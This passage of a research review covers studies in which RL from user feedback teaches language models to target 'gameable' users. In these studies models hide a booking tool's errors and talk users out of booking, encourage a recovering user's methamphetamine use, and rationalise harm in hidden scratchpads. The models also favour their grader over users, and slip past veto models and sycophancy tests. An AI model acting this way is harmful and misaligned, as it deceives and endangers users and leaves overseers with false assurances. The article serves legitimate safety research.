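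- **Constitution:** It checked replies against a long list of principles.
- **Five-point:** It rated harm from 1 to 5, and any conversation above 2 was out. The untrained model was already at roughly this level in therapy talk.
- **Negative training:** It used the general instruction, but the conversations it flagged became examples of what not to do.

Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining the five-point scale with negative training didn't combine their benefits.

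The booking result was the most surprising, because the veto model could see the tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The vetoes stopped the model from learning to claim false bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. Users who decide not to go may never suspect anything, because they won't discover that they have no ticket, as they eventually would after a false confirmation.

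In the forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the poor results to two failures. In booking and action advice, the veto model often didn't classify subtle persuasion as harmful. In therapy talk and political questions, it flagged most of the harm, and by the end it rejected almost all therapy conversations. But the model in training still learned from the few that remained. Among those, slightly worse replies got higher ratings than slightly better ones, and the model extrapolated from this to replies far worse than any it had trained on.

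If that explanation is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough. Developers would also have to make sure that slightly worse examples among the acceptable ones don't consistently get better ratings, which is much harder to check. The veto model might be more useful for screening replies before users see them, at least in the two settings where it detected most of the harm.

Carroll compared the booking result to whack-a-mole. Each detector removes one kind of manipulation, but the incentive remains and produces another that is harder to notice. An audience member asked whether a model could instead identify gameable users, so that developers could exclude those users' feedback from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained model could sometimes identify in its written reasoning which traits made a user gameable.

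### Why standard tests didn't detect the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first measures how far a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how far feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user says they like it or wrote it. The toxicity test has the model complete each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and counts the sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three:

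| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

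When all therapy users were gameable, two of the scores rose by half, which an attentive developer might have noticed. When only 2% were gameable, no scores rose. The test questions don't include a gameable user's profile, so the model answers them as it would answer most people. The booking model scored the same as the original model because none of the tests involves a tool that fails.

Safety data cut the therapy model's scores on these tests to well below the original model's, but did little to reduce the harm to therapy users. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

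An obvious remedy is to include the user's profile in the tests. A reader of the forum post asked whether this would reveal the harm, and whether it would be practical for developers to repeat the tests for each user whenever the model's memory of them changed. One team member replied that repeating them periodically would be practical and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all, since some had also got past the vetoes. Another reply from the team included a guess that the models would look much more sycophantic and toxic, and said they would try it. The methamphetamine check supports that guess, since adding two lines of profile reversed the model's advice.

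Developers can also have a language model judge conversations like those in the training data. Williams and colleagues found that this worked for overt harm in therapy talk and political questions, but was less reliable for the subtler behaviour in the other two settings. Outside testers generally can't use this method, because they don't have the training conversations and wouldn't know which cues to include.

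### Reasoning that justifies the harm

Language models often do better if they write out their reasoning before answering. Williams and colleagues didn't use written reasoning in training, but afterwards they asked the therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to plan its replies in a scratchpad that the user wouldn't see. This reasoning almost never led the model to decide against giving harmful advice.

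The model's reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. One gameable user was three days clean of methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. The reasoning in his case was that a therapist's duty was to make him feel hopeful, and that the drug was the key to doing so. It also included a plan to leave out the drug's negative effects. When the same user had the traits of a non-gameable one, the plan was to remind him of the dangers of relapse.

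Williams and colleagues call this RL-induced motivated reasoning (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. They tested it with a profile saying that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. In one scratchpad the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. In another it misread the profile and reasoned that he would die *without* the drug. The model advised him not to take the drug in just one of 20 attempts, which was the only time they saw its reasoning lead it away from encouraging harm.

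In rare cases the model wrote that it wanted to exploit the user's vulnerabilities or keep control over him. These statements are weak evidence that it intended to manipulate him. The scratchpad instructions told the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation, because its reasoning was otherwise shallow and vague. A model under such instructions will produce a motive whether or not it affected the answer. When asked directly, the same model also said that recommending substance use is never excusable.

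Later work gives more reason for caution. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models developing motivated reasoning during ordinary reinforcement learning, again without any training on the reasoning itself, when their instructions conflict with what training rewarded. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models often switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations after it finished reasoning detected this better than a language model that read all of the written reasoning. Classifiers applied before the model wrote anything did as well as that language model.

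## How well the findings hold beyond the original experiments

Williams and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users, and Lang and colleagues worked with examples that have only a few possible outcomes. Their results are a warning about real products only if four things are true:

1. Some real people reward replies that mislead or harm them.
2. Developers train on those people's feedback.
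3. Training finds such weaknesses and exploits them.
4. Ordinary safety tests miss the result.

### Real people's ratings

An obvious objection to the user-feedback study is that language models, not real users, supplied the ratings. Such ratings depend a lot on which model plays the user. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the original settings and had Llama-3.1-8B play the users. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same replies on the same ten-point scale, its ratings were within one point of Llama's only 12% of the time, although the two models ranked the replies in a roughly similar order.

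Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough, since their model learned to target such users when they made up only 2% of the total. This addresses doubts about how common such users are, but only experiments with people can establish whether real people's ratings reward bad replies in the first place.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a text, or programs it had written. RLHF made the model more convincing but no more correct. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often and incorrect programs about 18 points more often. The researchers also trained a model that was rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly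 or fell. On the questions, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so people tended to say they were unsure.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between approval and benefit in shopping advice. Their chatbot had access to each product's features, but customers had to ask about them. When they trained it on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose while their benefit fell. One trained model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

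Their remedy is to ask for the rating after the evaluator has seen what happens next. If U(s) is how good outcome s is for the user, the two kinds of feedback measure

immediate: Σₛ b(s) U(s)  hindsight: Σₛ P(s) U(s)

Here b is what the user believes after the conversation, much like the evaluator's belief B in Lang and colleagues' model. P is a forecast by a separate simulation. The chatbot can change b by raising false hopes. It can't change P if the simulation ignores what the chatbot said, so it gains nothing by misleading the user, even if the forecast is inaccurate.

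Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. In the table, true utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the buyer's requirement, 0 for no purchase and up to 1, depending on the price, for a suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
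| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants in this experiment couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements, and a language model provided the training feedback.

Feedback given in hindsight also has to come late enough for the consequences to show. Someone who skips their medication may feel fine the next day, as the simulated users in the action-advice setting did.

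Evidence about people who knowingly reward bad advice is thinner. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

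But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to product feedback because its votes come from real users of an open platform. Preference for validation was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Such users resemble the gameable users in the simulations, although the data don't record whether anyone was harmed.

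### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update is the clearest evidence that a major developer has trained on user ratings and had problems with sycophancy. The update included a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

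Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version.

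The user trial was a poor safeguard here because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to get. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when such trials look good.

In this episode, a thumbs-up signal probably contributed to sycophancy in a product used by very many people, but the episode doesn't confirm that the model learned to target vulnerable users. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI also blames the combination of changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback.

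### Repeating the experiment with 11 models

Williams and colleagues used models from only two families and one main training method. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models from five model series, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half of the users were gameable. All users had originally been gameable in action advice and political questions, so Eshuijs and colleagues rewrote some of the messages to create a second group that was not. Gameable users now sounded as if they wanted validation or were set in their political views.

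The researchers trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each model wrote five replies to the same message, and training made the replies that rated above the group's average more likely. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The researchers measured targeting by how much higher this score was for gameable users than for others, and took each model's largest gap during training.

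Targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting. Larger models exploited these users more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). The political result is fragile, since leaving out a single model lowered the correlation to as little as 0.12.

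To find out why, they changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk:

- **A therapist's role:** Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the positive correlation.
- **Stated vulnerability:** Adding a description of the user as easily influenced shifted the result slightly further, but not reliably.
- **No difference in style:** When gameable users no longer wrote differently from others, the correlations came close to those in therapy talk.

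Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a user described as vulnerable. They also seem better at noticing and using unstated cues, such as an approval-seeking tone. This fits a puzzling result from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to target users by favourite colour faster than by descriptions of how gullible they were.

The reward also left room for good behaviour. Among replies to gameable users, the harm score explained 65% of the variation in ratings in political questions, 29% in action advice and only 5% in therapy talk. Asking the user questions raised the rating in both advice settings. Larger models in therapy talk could therefore get high ratings with much less harm. (The 5% may partly reflect how few very harmful replies the models wrote there, so it doesn't prove that these users cared less about encouragement.)

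### Why rare replies matter

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that GRPO offers some protection because it can only reinforce replies that the model already gives fairly often. If a safety-trained model encourages drug use in 1% of its replies, a group of five replies would contain such a reply about 5% of the time. Williams and colleagues instead picked the ten best-rated conversations out of 160. At the same 1% rate, 160 conversations would contain at least one such reply 80% of the time, and if that reply gets a top rating, it makes up a tenth of the good examples.

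Two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction and safety training showed as much targeting in therapy talk as the smallest chat models. Chat models of the same size showed little or none, so size alone doesn't protect users. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training, though the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the rest of a chat model's training. They also argue that training on replies from other sources would bypass the protection, but didn't test this.

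Their models are small by current standards. Half of the users were gameable, so the experiment doesn't test whether GRPO would also find gameable users if they made up only 2% of the total.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer evidence from a much more capable model, OpenAI's o3. They studied versions saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training. They asked whether the model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even if users or developers want something else. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the user is also the grader, so doing what the grader rewards is hard to distinguish from doing what the user wants.

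The researchers trained two copies of each version of o3 on thousands of invented documents. In one test, the first copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's documents claimed the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly did what the grader rewards over what users and developers wanted as training went on.

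This result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to serve whoever scores it. But the documents described automated graders of code, so the result doesn't establish how a model would treat people who rate its responses with a thumbs up.

### Where sycophancy comes from

If feedback training exploits people's liking for agreement, sycophancy should increase at that stage. Three papers from 2026 disagree about how much it does.

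Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it must. In the idealised version of RLHF, training turns the original probability π₀(y) of a reply y into

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(k·r(y))

where r is the learned reward and k is how hard training pushes. Take a user who states a false belief. The model becomes more likely to agree exactly when the average of e^(k·r) is higher over the replies that agree than over those that correct the user.

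For example, if every agreeing reply has reward 1 and every correction has reward 0, training with k = 1 raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 40%, but a model that starts at 1% stays below 3%. Good initial behaviour therefore protects the user only when training is weak. With k = 5, the model that starts at 1% ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score replies that agreed with a user's mistake and replies that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they drew several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They also conjecture that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because that person may believe the mistake. This would make feedback from users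 riskier than feedback from annotators, but they haven't tested it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, once the models had learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

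These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, the average effect can be small or even negative. Yang and colleagues also found that, for all three models, the preferred replies in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Other AI models wrote many of the example answers, so preference training of those models may have contributed indirectly.

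Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that a general human taste for flattery explains much of models' inappropriate agreement, and they look at two other sources. One is the instructions given to AI judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and trained a small model using judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed.

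Personalisation had the larger effect. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference.

So finding sycophancy in a released model is weak evidence that user feedback caused it. The experiments of Williams and colleagues avoid this problem because they compared the same model before and after training on feedback. The personalisation result suggests that some models already treat users differently before any such training, which could then amplify the difference.

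### Whether tests would catch it

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests didn't detect the harm after training. Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks could predict, before training, which models would learn to exploit users, and found that they mostly couldn't. For instance, resistance to jailbreaks had almost no correlation with later targeting of users in the two advice settings.

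Sycophancy scores were the main exception. Models that scored as less sycophantic exploited users much less in action advice, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was −0.57 in political questions, which isn't statistically significant, and +0.31 in therapy talk. The benchmark measures how readily a model adopts the user's stated opinion, so it makes sense that it predicted exploitation best in action advice, where the model had to infer from the user's tone what they wanted to hear. A discrimination benchmark also correlated significantly with targeting in two settings, but in opposite directions, so it wouldn't be much use as a warning.

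A model's behaviour before training didn't help predict its behaviour afterwards. In the therapy-talk environment, none of the three largest Qwen models targeted gameable users before training, but after training one of them exploited those users more than the two smallest models did.

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the original study, have since worked on a more realistic test at OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Because the messages come from real users, they can contain cues that a fixed set of test questions lacks.

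They tested the simulation on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. Across all 20 tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's figure was 84%. The new model was also less likely to identify the simulation as a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

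The predictions of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Such differences matter in cases like the failed flight booking, where the test has to reproduce what the tool returned.

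The method also generates only one new reply, so it can miss manipulation that builds up over a conversation. It would catch the targeting that Williams and colleagues found in 2024 only if the replay included whatever the product has stored about the user and the grader recognised the harm. A large sample would contain many gameable users even if they made up only 2% of the total, but the grader might still miss the harm. The veto model in the original experiments often missed the subtler persuasion in booking conversations.
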